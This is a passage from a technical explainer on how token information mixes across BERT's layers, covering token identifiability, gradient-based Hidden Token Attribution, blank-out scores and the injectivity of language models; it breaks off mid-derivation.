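# Token mixing across the layers of BERT: token identifiability, attention rollout and measures of token contribution

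## What happens to a token's vector inside BERT?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018. It turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and other programs use those vectors to classify sentences, answer questions or find names. BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use it widely, and many studies of how language models work internally have used it as their test case.

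Each layer of BERT computes one vector, called a hidden state, for every position in the text. Researchers commonly treat the hidden state at the position of "dog" as the model's representation of "dog". But every layer also brings in information from the other positions, which researchers call context mixing. By the last layer, the vector at "dog" has gone through twelve rounds of mixing. Whether it still represents "dog" depends on what each layer does.

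### The model and its training

*BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) describes two sizes of the model. Most studies of hidden states use the smaller one, BERT-base, which has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so that "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". BERT also uses special tokens. [CLS] opens every sequence, and classifiers use its final hidden state as a summary of the whole sequence. [SEP] marks the end of a stretch of text, and [MASK] takes the place of a hidden word during training.

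The vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ is a sum of three learned vectors:

$$x_i = \text{word piece}_i + \text{segment}_i + \text{position}_i$$

When the input has two stretches of text, the segment vector marks which one a token belongs to. Even before any mixing, $x_i$ encodes more than the word, so two occurrences of "the" in one sentence have different input vectors.

BERT learned by filling in missing words in about 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia, and by judging whether one stretch of text really followed another. For the first task, the training program picked 15% of the token positions at random, and BERT predicted the original token at each one from the final hidden state there. The program replaced the token with [MASK] at 80% of the picked positions, replaced it with a random token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. In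 Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stays the same.

This recipe rewards both mixing in information from other tokens and keeping the token itself. At a masked position, all the useful information is elsewhere in the text, so training rewards mixing. When a picked position shows an ordinary token, that token is the right answer about half the time. Nothing in the input marks the position as picked, so training also rewards keeping the token somewhere in the vector at every position. Devlin and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving some words unchanged. They also tried other proportions. With [MASK] at every picked position, frozen hidden states scored slightly lower as features for finding names (94.0 instead of 94.9). They had expected a loss because [MASK] never occurs in ordinary use, but the vectors may also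 have kept less information about the visible token, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

### One layer, step by step

BERT's layers follow the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is $e_i^l$, with $e_i^0 = x_i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Within a single layer, $e_i$ is the vector that enters and $e_i'$ is the vector that leaves.

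Each attention head $h$ multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and so produces three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i^h = e_i W_Q^h + b_Q^h, \qquad k_i^h = e_i W_K^h + b_K^h, \qquad v_i^h = e_i W_V^h + b_V^h$$

The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$, including $i$ itself. A softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are all positive and sum to one:

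$$\alpha_{i,j}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{64}\right)}$$

The division by $\sqrt{64}$ keeps large dot products from pushing the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, v_j^h$$

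This sum is the only step in the layer that moves information from one position to another. Every later step in the layer acts on each position separately.

The twelve heads' outputs, laid end to end, make a vector of 768 numbers again, and the layer multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$. Because this multiplication is linear, one can cut $W_O$ into twelve slices, one per head, and move each slice inside the sum, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues did in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). The output of the attention step is then

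$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, f^h(e_j), \qquad f^h(e_j) = \left(e_j W_V^h + b_V^h\right) W_O^h$$

Here $f^h(e_j)$ is the transformed vector. The new form is the same computation, but it shows that position $j$ contributes a weight times a vector, so the vector's length matters as much as the weight. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a transformed vector of length 1 adds less than a weight of 0.2 on one of length 5.

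Next comes the residual connection. The layer adds the old vector $e_i$ to the attention output and normalizes the sum:

$$u_i = \text{LN}(a_i + e_i), \qquad \text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(y)$ and $s(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 numbers in $y$, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The old vector thus has a direct path through the attention step, but $s(y)$ depends on the whole sum, so a large addition from the context shrinks the old vector's part along with everything else. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless gives an exact way to split the normalized vector by source.

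Last, a feed-forward network transforms the vector, and a second residual connection and normalization follow:

$$e_i' = \text{LN}\left(u_i + \text{GELU}(u_i W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2\right)$$

$W_1$ expands the vector to 3,072 numbers and $W_2$ brings it back to 768. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The feed-forward network adds no new context, but it can amplify or erase what the attention heads added. Its two matrices hold about 4.7 million weights, compared with about 2.4 million in all the layer's attention matrices. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) criticizes earlier measures of mixing for leaving out the feed-forward network.

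### What attention connects above the first layer

Diagrams of attention usually show lines between words, with a thick line from "hairy" to "dog" if the weight is large. This is a fair description of the first layer. The input vector at "dog" represents only the token "dog", its position and its segment, so any information that attention moves from that position to "hairy" comes from "dog".

The description already fails at the second layer. The softmax gives no position a weight of exactly zero, so after the first layer every position has taken in a little of every other. The vector at "dog" now includes some information from "my", "is" and "hairy". A large weight from "hairy" to "dog" could mean that the head is collecting information about the dog or information that the first layer moved there from "my", and the weight alone can't distinguish the two. The number of possible routes multiplies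 with each layer. With [CLS] and [SEP], "my dog is hairy" has six tokens, and information from "my" can reach the final hidden state at "hairy" by $6^{11}$ (about 363 million) different routes through the layers in between.

The residual connection has the same problem, though it is easier to overlook. It passes on the position's own vector, but above the first layer that vector no longer represents the position's token alone. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that it is already the output of earlier mixing. Even a layer that takes in no new context would therefore pass on the context mixed in by the layers below.

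Much earlier research did not make this distinction. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, listed papers that drew attention as lines between words, papers that added up the attention a position received across several layers, and papers that trained classifiers on hidden states to find properties of a word without asking how much of the word those states still contained. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, raised a similar objection to explaining predictions by attention weights. They argued that a weight describes one point in the computation, whereas someone who wants to know which input words mattered needs the entire path from input to output. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, distinguished "embedding attention", which runs between the vectors of neighbouring layers,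 from "token attention", which runs from a hidden state back to the input tokens. BERT computes only embedding attention, so researchers have to estimate token attention.

The word-to-word reading may still be accurate enough in practice, depending on how much mixing takes place, which has to be measured. If each layer mixed in very little, the vector at "dog" would remain mostly "dog" and the pictures would be harmless approximations.

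### Recovery, contribution and dependence

This question also covers three empirical questions that are easy to confuse, although the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others: whether one can recover the token at a position from its hidden state alone, how much of that hidden state came from the token, and whether the model's prediction depends on the token.

A token can be recovered from its hidden state even when it contributes only a small part of that state. Suppose a hidden state is nine parts context and one part its own token, but the token's part lies in directions that the context never uses. A simple linear map can then identify the token every time. Something similar seems to happen in BERT, where Brunner and colleagues found that most tokens could be recovered even from the last layer, despite heavy mixing. They took this as a reason to measure contribution separately,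 since a vector is not equivalent to a token just because the token can be recovered from it.

The opposite is also possible. If a layer kept only whether a noun is plural and added no context, the hidden states of "cats" and "dogs" in the same sentence would be identical. Nobody could tell which state belonged to which word, although each came wholly from its own token.

Dependence is also different, because a prediction does not use all the hidden states. When BERT fills in a masked word, it computes the answer from only the final hidden state at the masked position. The final hidden state at "dog" may therefore preserve "dog" perfectly and still have no effect on the prediction. "Dog" affects the prediction only through the information that attention heads carry from its position to the masked one, directly or through other positions.

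### Gradients, blanked-out words and rank correlation

Two families of scores estimate dependence, and researchers have used both as yardsticks for measures of mixing.

Gradient scores start from a single number $f$ that the model produces, such as the probability of the correct word. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ is a vector of 768 numbers, each the rate at which $f$ changes with the corresponding number in the input vector $x_i$. Its length, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2$, is the simplest score for token $i$. Using a hidden state in place of the output gives a measure of how much token $i$ contributes to that state.

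The length of a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the input, and that is not the same as how much the input supplied. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the gap with a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the sums invested. But suppose somebody puts 1,000 into the first investment and 50 into the second. The first then yields 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 500. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the right amounts, and the version for word vectors is a dot product known as gradient times input:

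$$\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

Bastings and Filippova reserve "sensitivity" for the plain gradient and "saliency" for scores like this one, which also depend on the actual input.

For a linear model, gradient times input equals the amount the output would fall if the input were set to zero. BERT is far from linear, so its scores only extrapolate from the effect of tiny changes. They can fail badly when the predicted probability is close to 1, because the gradient is then close to zero even if deleting the word would make the prediction wrong. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over many points on a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

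The blank-out score avoids gradients altogether. One replaces a single token with [UNK], the token for unknown words, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ falls:

$$b_i = p(y \mid \text{full input}) - p(y \mid \text{input with token } i \text{ replaced by [UNK]})$$

Abnar and Zuidema used blank-out scores to judge attention-based measures on a task where a model must predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* gives an example in which a BERT model trained further on grammatical agreement had to choose between "were" and "is". The subject, "pictures", had a blank-out score of 0.99, so without that word the model lost almost all its confidence in the right verb.

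The score can overstate or understate a token's contribution. A text with a token removed differs from the texts the model learned from, and Bastings and Filippova warn that a fall in probability may reflect the strangeness of the input instead of the missing information. Redundancy can make the score too low. In "these pictures", both words show that the verb must be plural, so a model could do without either one, and both would score near zero even if removing them together changed the answer. Ancona and colleagues observed more generally that the results of such tests depend strongly on how many features are removed at a time.

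To compare two sets of scores, researchers mostly use Spearman rank correlation. It replaces the scores by their ranks and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without ties, and with $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of token $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Ranks are convenient because attention weights, gradients and probabilities are on different scales. But ranks omit the sizes of the scores, which matter when one word decides the answer. Suppose four tokens have blank-out scores of 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. A measure that swaps the top two and a measure that swaps the bottom two both have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the blank-out scores, although only the first measure ranks the wrong token highest.

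## Can the input token be recovered from a hidden state?

If the hidden state at "dog" still represents "dog", one should at least be able to tell from the vector which token of the text it belongs to. Brunner and colleagues turned this minimum requirement into a test and named it token identifiability. In their definition, a hidden state $e_i^l$ is identifiable if some function $c$ leads from it back to its own input vector:

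$$c(e_i^l) = x_i$$

The function need not reproduce $x_i$ number for number. Its output only has to lie closer to $x_i$ than to the input vector of any other token in the same sequence. The function therefore has two parts: a map $g_l$, which turns the 768 numbers of a hidden state at layer $l$ into 768 new numbers, and a search for the nearest input vector:

$$c_l(e_i^l) = \underset{x_j,\; 1 \le j \le n}{\arg\min} \; d\left(g_l(e_i^l),\, x_j\right)$$

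The distance $d$ is either the straight-line (L2) distance or the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

### The experiment

For "my dog is hairy", a test of layer 12 applies the map to the final hidden state at "dog" and compares the result with six input vectors: those of the four words, [CLS] and [SEP]. The token is identified correctly if the nearest vector is the input vector of "dog". The token identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens identified correctly.

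Brunner and colleagues ran this test on the development set of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), a collection of sentence pairs. The set has 408 examples of 26 to 92 tokens each, 21,723 tokens in all. They compared three kinds of map. The first leaves the hidden state unchanged for the search. The second is linear and multiplies the hidden state by a learned 768 × 768 matrix. The third is a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They trained the linear map and the network separately for each layer, once to minimize cosine distance and once to minimize L2 distance. They repeated the main experiment ten times with different random splits of the data, using 70% for training, 15% to decide when to stop training and 15% for testing, and kept each sentence within one part.

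Testing on new sentences matters because the definition alone is very easy to satisfy. If no two hidden states in a finite collection are identical, a lookup table can map each one to its token. A single matrix has a much harder task when it must recover tokens from sentences it was not trained on, so a high score shows that the hidden state encodes the token in a simple, regular form. A low score is less conclusive, since a better map might exist.

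### Results from layer to layer

Without any training, the search works well up to about layer 4, with most hidden states still closer to their own input vector than to any other in the text. After that, its success rate falls roughly linearly. Much of this fall is not a loss of information, because a learned linear map with cosine distance still recovers 93% of the tokens from layer 12, where random guessing would be right about 1.7% of the time. The small network does almost exactly as well as the linear map.

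The results were similar on two other datasets, CoLA and MNLI. CoLA consists of single sentences averaging 11 tokens, so guessing at random would succeed 9% of the time. MNLI consists of sentence pairs averaging 39 tokens.

Brunner and colleagues also trained a map on one layer and applied it to the others. The map from layer 1 got worse quickly on higher layers and fell below 70% at layers 11 and 12. The map from layer 12 scored 94% on its own layer and did almost steadily better on earlier ones. They concluded that the nature of token identity changes across the layers. The residual connections may explain the asymmetry. A map for layer 1 can use any direction in which the tokens differ there, including directions that later layers overwrite, whereas a map for layer 12 can use only directions that remain at the last layer, which the lower layers also have.

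The last layer is unusual in that even the map from layer 11 suddenly lost accuracy when applied to layer 12. Brunner and colleagues attributed the drop to training BERT to judge whether one stretch of text follows another. This task uses only the final hidden state at [CLS], and they took it to be a separate, later phase of training. But Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on this task and on filling in missing words at the same time, and filling in missing words needs the final hidden states at ordinary positions. It seems at least as likely that the last layer changes the vectors to suit the classifier that predicts words from them.

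Another version of the test used the map to try to recover the input vector one, two or three places to the left or right. This worked far less well than recovering the token at the same position, and it got worse with distance and depth. Results also differed between left and right neighbours, although BERT attends in both directions. So "dog" is easier to recover than "my" or "is" from the hidden state at "dog", which is the best support in these experiments for the usual reading of hidden states.

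### Direction and length

Cosine distance gave better results than L2 distance, so Brunner and colleagues conjectured that BERT stores most of a token's identity in the angle of the vector. In a further experiment, whose results are consistent with this, they tried to match each hidden state to its counterpart one layer below, again without training. The search succeeded for most tokens and did better with cosine distance than with L2 distance, so a single layer changes the direction of a vector less than its length.

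The difference between the two distances is only indirect evidence, because a map trained on L2 distance also has to get the length of the target right, which makes its task harder. The design of the linear map gives a more direct argument. The map has no added constant, so if one multiplies a hidden state by a positive number $k$, the output grows by the same factor and its angle to every input vector stays the same:

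$$\cos\left(k\, e_i^l W,\; x_j\right) = \cos\left(e_i^l W,\; x_j\right)$$

The 93% must therefore come from the hidden state's direction, not its length. The length could carry little extra information anyway, because layer normalization gives every vector the same spread before the learned rescaling.

### Could position alone give the answer?

The target $x_i$ includes the position vector, and no two tokens in a text share a position. If a hidden state kept only the fact that it belongs to the third position, a map could still produce something close to the third position vector, and the search would pick the right token without any information about the word. The 93% result at layer 12 therefore does not show that 93% of the hidden states still identify their words.

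MRPC makes the problem worse because its sentence pairs repeat many words. In one example from Brunner and colleagues, about a company's "pie business", the two sentences contain nearly the same phrases, and 31 of the 42 tokens occur more than once. A map that recovered only the word would have to choose at random among the copies, and would find the right position for about 26 of the 42 tokens, or 62%. If pairs like this are typical, a rate of 93% requires some information about position or segment as well. In this example, the word and segment together would identify every token except two occurrences of "the" in the first sentence.

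Brunner and colleagues responded to the concern about position by citing *Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019), which found that BERT discards much positional information after layer 3. They argued that BERT cannot be using position alone to track tokens, because tokens remain identifiable far above that layer.

Lin and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to detect a token's position in its sentence from a single hidden state, with one classifier for each position from the second to the ninth. The classifiers were almost perfect in layers 1 to 3, but from layer 4 on, accuracy fell sharply for the later of these positions. It always stayed higher than for input vectors without the position vector, so some positional information remained in all twelve layers.

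Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, obtained much the same curve with a classifier that chose among 300 positions. The classifier was nearly perfect in the lowest three layers, and its accuracy then gradually declined. They also traced an extreme value in the hidden states, the 557th of 768, to the position embedding for the first position. This value stands out in every layer and contributes more than any other to the prediction of position.

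A newer encoder with BERT-style position vectors loses position information later and more steeply. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) measures how much of the variation in position a classifier can explain from the model's hidden states. The share starts at 99%, is still 82% one layer before the end, and drops to 24% in the last layer according to the results table (the text gives 34%). For positions spread evenly over 512 places, even 82% leaves a typical error of about 63 places, more than the average length of an MRPC example.

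The reply is therefore right that position alone is unlikely to identify the correct token 93% of the time when the exact position can no longer be read from the state. But rough information about position or segment could still help a great deal once the word has narrowed the choice to two or three copies. Brunner and colleagues did not measure how much word and position each contribute to the 93%. Measuring this would require using the word-piece vector alone as the target and the whole vocabulary as candidates.

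### Reading the word from the whole vocabulary

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) came close to such a test, without training a map, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. BERT's output layer predicts the word at each position from its final hidden state. They applied it to the hidden states of every layer, although it had been trained only on the last. The texts were film reviews without masked words, and the output layer had to choose each word from the entire vocabulary but did not have to identify its position.

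In BERT-base, the correct input token could be recovered from the intermediate layers more than 80% of the time. Accuracy was clearly lower for BERT-large, especially in its lower layers. Kao and colleagues argued from this difference that residual connections and layer normalization cannot fully explain the result, since both models have them.

This is better evidence that the word itself survives than the 93% is. The errors suggest that the hidden state moves from the exact token towards other words that would fit in the same place. In a review that begins with "it's", the apostrophe came out as "was" at several layers, as if the vector represented the verb that the context called for. At layer 12, "bitter", the start of "bittersweet", came out as "sad".

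### Kept or reconstructed?

This movement makes the results of any test on the upper layers harder to interpret. BERT learned to predict the word at each selected position, and in ordinary text the word that best fits a position is usually the one already there. A test could therefore recover "dog" from a final hidden state either because the state retains information about the input token or because the context made "dog" the best guess.

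Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found signs of such reconstruction. They did not use BERT-base but trained their own six-layer models, one of them on BERT's masked-word task. To measure how much a hidden state reveals about its token, they collected the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted the states of each layer into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between token $T$ and cluster $C$:

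$$I(T; C) = \sum_{t,\,c} p(t, c) \, \log \frac{p(t, c)}{p(t)\, p(c)}$$

The mutual information between an input token and the cluster containing its hidden state is zero if the cluster reveals nothing about the token, and it grows as the cluster narrows down which token it was. In the model trained to predict masked words, it fell over the lower layers and rose again in the top two. Voita and colleagues called these two stages context encoding and token reconstruction. They reasoned that the recovered information must come from other positions, because a vector that went through the layers on its own could not gain information about its token.

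Part of the recovery may be an effect of the clustering method. Clusters capture only the main differences between vectors, so information that was present all along may only have become more prominent. A second check, which counted how often a hidden state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, gave a similar curve but has the same weakness.

In another experiment, Voita and colleagues replaced some words with random ones. At these positions, the hidden states contained less information about the random word with each layer and more about the original word, which the model had to infer from the context. The information in the top layer at these positions is therefore largely a prediction. If BERT-base behaves the same way, the linear map may recover some tokens from layer 12 because BERT has predicted them again.

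### Other words in the same vector

A hidden state also contains much information about words at other positions. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, built sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", and trained small neural networks to answer questions about one word from BERT's final hidden state at another. One question was whether the subject is singular or plural, given only the vector at "questioned". Each question had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences. No other word in the sentence gave a clue to the answer, and older word vectors that ignore context did no better than chance.

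BERT's vectors did much better. The other words' vectors could often be used to tell almost perfectly whether a noun was singular or plural and whether it named something animate. The subject's gender was harder to recover, with an accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results changed little when Klafka and Ettinger put extra words between the two positions.

The researchers then had the networks identify the word itself from 30 nouns or verbs. The networks scored far above chance but well below 100%, and the information was spread fairly evenly across BERT's vectors for the sentence. Klafka and Ettinger concluded that hidden states encode general features of the surrounding words more strongly than the words' exact identities. This fits the poor recovery of neighbours in the MRPC experiment. It also shows why recovering a word from a vector is not enough to establish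 what the vector represents. For example, the vector at "the" does not represent the subject just because the subject can be recovered from it.

### The proof that language models are injective

In another family of models, decoder-only transformers, the entire text can in principle be recovered from the hidden state at the last token. This is the design behind GPT and most chatbots. These models read from left to right, so the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that they are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token.

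The proof compares two prompts $s$ and $s'$ by the squared distance between their last hidden states, $r$, as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \left\lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Every part of the model is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, and so is $h$. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area in a plane. One choice of weights that keeps the two prompts apart is therefore enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's input vector through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ.

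Random starting weights then have probability zero of making two prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so the probability of a collision remains zero after training. Because the vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, this holds for all pairs of prompts at once. One can still build collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same input vector.

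The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, so hidden states that are very close together could become identical in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a pair as a collision if its distance was below 0.000001. They found no collisions in any of their models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

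von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to each layer separately and checked Llama 3 and Qwen models. There were no collisions at full precision or when the hidden states had 8 bits per number. At 4 bits a few appeared, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs also moved closer together as the prompts got longer. von Strauss points out that common training shortcuts, such as clipping gradients or using low-precision updates, fall outside the guarantee.

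### Recovering a prompt in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one produces exactly that state. It then uses the first token to find the second in the same way, and so on to the end. A text of $T$ tokens takes at most $T$ times as many trials as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and SIPIT uses gradients to find good candidates early. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when candidates were tried in random order. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient way to recover the prompt from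 that state to future work.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests a different search on GPT-2's last layer. The program adjusts an artificial input vector by gradient descent until the model's hidden state matches the target, then looks for a real token nearby. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts without an error. With more steps and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Most failures were common function words, whose input vectors lie close to many others. SIPIT was faster on the same kind of prompt and recovered 100% exactly. But the slower search's errors are easy to detect, because the mismatch with the target states jumps by many orders of magnitude after a wrong token. The failures therefore come from the search and do not show that the hidden states lack the information.

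The proof does not cover BERT, because BERT's attention runs in both directions. The smoothness argument doesn't seem to depend on reading from left to right, and BERT consists of similar parts, so a comparable theorem may well hold for it, but neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss proves one. SIPIT would not work on BERT, because even the first hidden state depends on every token in the text. One could not check a guess for the first token without guessing all the others.

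Weak evidence suggests that BERT also keeps the hidden states of similar texts distinct. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) describes an experiment on 500 texts in which single tokens were replaced with those that disturbed the model least. The difference between the original and altered hidden states grew with depth, except at the last layer.

### Why exact recovery does not measure a token's share

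Even if BERT were perfectly invertible, we would still not know how much of the vector at "dog" comes from "dog", because injectivity concerns the whole text. If the last hidden state of a 20-token prompt determines the prompt, it determines all 20 tokens equally well, but it cannot consist mainly of every one of the 20.

Even a single number can hold two tokens in very unequal shares. Give every token in the vocabulary a number from 0 to 29,999, and combine two tokens $a$ and $b$ like this:

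$$h = a + \frac{b}{100{,}000}$$

With $a = 17$ and $b = 4{,}201$, $h$ is 17.04201. We can recover both tokens exactly, $a$ from the whole part and $b$ from the five decimals. Yet changing $b$ always moves $h$ by less than 0.3, while changing $a$ can move it by thousands. If the two tokens swapped roles, we could still recover both exactly, but their shares would be reversed.

The linear map's success reveals something about how the model arranges its vectors because the map is so simple. A sufficiently flexible map can succeed almost anywhere. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that non-linear maps could match the hidden states of randomly initialized networks to the steps of a chosen algorithm with over 80% accuracy, although the networks had learned nothing. Even so, the linear map's success at layer 12 is compatible with Brunner and colleagues' own gradient measure,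 by which each token accounts for only a small share of its hidden state there.

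## How much of a hidden state comes from its own token?

Brunner and colleagues measured how much a token contributes to the hidden state at its position, using a gradient score they named Hidden Token Attribution. By this score, a token typically accounts for 31% of that hidden state after BERT's first layer and 11% after the last. These shares depend heavily on how one defines a contribution. Even though the last layer's share is low, 93% of the tokens can be recovered from that layer.

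### Hidden Token Attribution

The score measures how strongly the hidden state at position $i$ reacts to a small change in the input vector of token $j$. Each of the 768 numbers in $e_i^l$ changes at its own rate with each of the 768 numbers in $x_j$, so the gradient is a matrix of about 590,000 rates. Hidden Token Attribution takes the length of this matrix and divides it by the sum of the lengths for all tokens in the text:

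$$c_{i \leftarrow j}^l = \frac{\left\lVert \partial e_i^l / \partial x_j \right\rVert}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left\lVert \partial e_i^l / \partial x_k \right\rVert}$$

Brunner and colleagues write the length as an L2 norm. The simplest reading of this is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. The scores for one hidden state lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The token's share of the hidden state at its own position is $c_{i \leftarrow i}^l$.

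Because the score is computed for a hidden state and needs no task, Brunner and colleagues could apply it to BERT as Google released it. They used the length of the gradient instead of its dot product with the input because they wanted to measure how much a token influences the hidden state, and there was no decision that the token could count for or against.

The gradient has a clear advantage over attention weights because it covers every route from the input token to the hidden state, through all the attention heads, feed-forward networks and normalizations. But like any gradient score, it extrapolates from tiny changes, and replacing "dog" with "cat" is a large change. Most of the directions in which an input vector can move also lead to no real word, yet every direction counts equally in the length.

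Some of what the gradient assigns to a token isn't information about that token. The input at "dog" affects the query at "dog", which affects how much the heads at that position take from each token. If a small change to "dog" makes a head take more from "hairy" and less from "my", the whole resulting change in the hidden state counts towards "dog".

### Shares in BERT from layer to layer

On the MRPC sentence pairs, the median own-token share fell with every layer, from 30.6% after layer 1 to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In a text of 58 tokens, about the average for this dataset, each token's share would be 1.7% if all contributed equally. Even after the last layer, the median own-token share is about six times that.

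In the first three layers, each token was also always the largest single contributor to its own hidden state. From layer 4 on, another token sometimes contributed more, in 18% of cases at layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers. The linear map failed on only about 7% of tokens at layer 12, so it must have recovered at least 23% of all tokens from hidden states to which another token had contributed more.

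Brunner and colleagues also grouped the shares by word class. After the first layer, most classes had similar medians, below 35%, while [CLS] kept more than 40%. At layer 4, the shares of [CLS] and [SEP] fell sharply, and most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs began to keep a larger share than determiners, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. This difference was still present at layer 12. It is therefore somewhat safer to read a hidden state as its own token when the token is a content word such as "dog" than when it is a function word such as "the".

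The shares were very similar on MNLI and slightly larger on CoLA, whose texts are much shorter. Brunner and colleagues attribute the difference to length. But if all tokens contributed equally, each share would be 9% on CoLA, more than five times as large as on MRPC, so the increase is surprisingly small. Perhaps distant tokens contribute so little that their absence from shorter texts barely changes the other shares. On CoLA, it was also slightly more common for another token to contribute more than the token at the position. Length does not explain this as easily, because shorter texts have fewer other tokens that could do so.

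### Where the context comes from

At every depth, neighbouring tokens contributed more to a hidden state, on average, than tokens further away. The contribution of immediate neighbours peaked in the first layers, while that of tokens more than ten places away peaked in the deeper ones. The attention mechanism has no built-in preference for neighbours, so Brunner and colleagues concluded that BERT learned this preference from its training text.

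They also traced single words in the sentence pair about the "pie business". The hidden state at "he" took most of its context from "said", and the one at "strategy" took its context from "growth". At "fit", nearby words contributed most in the lower layers, while the verb's object, "strategy", and the matching verb in the other sentence contributed most towards the top.

[CLS] is an exception to the local pattern. Its hidden state came mainly from tokens around the first [SEP], which marks the border between the two sentences and lies about 30 positions away. The tokens directly before and after that [SEP] contributed most, and the second sentence seemed to contribute more than the first. Brunner and colleagues suspected that this comes from the sentence-pair task in BERT's training, for which the border is clearly relevant. Comparing BERT with a model trained without that task would test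 this.

### How a 10% share allows full recovery

The earlier case of a hidden state that is nine parts context and one part token can be written out exactly. Let $x$ be a vector of $k$ numbers that stands for the token, $c$ a vector of $k$ numbers that stands for the context, and

$$h = 0.1\,Ux + 0.9\,Vc$$

a hidden state with at least $2k$ numbers. The matrices $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length one and is at right angles to the others in its matrix. The two matrices also write into orthogonal subspaces, so every column of $U$ is at right angles to every column of $V$. In symbols, $U^\top U = V^\top V = I$ and $U^\top V = 0$.

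The gradient of $h$ with respect to $x$ is $0.1\,U$, with length $0.1\sqrt{k}$. The gradient with respect to $c$ is $0.9\,V$, with length $0.9\sqrt{k}$. Hidden Token Attribution therefore gives the token exactly 10%. Now apply the transpose of $U$, which is a linear map of the kind used in the recovery test:

$$U^\top h = 0.1\,U^\top U x + 0.9\,U^\top V c = 0.1\,x$$

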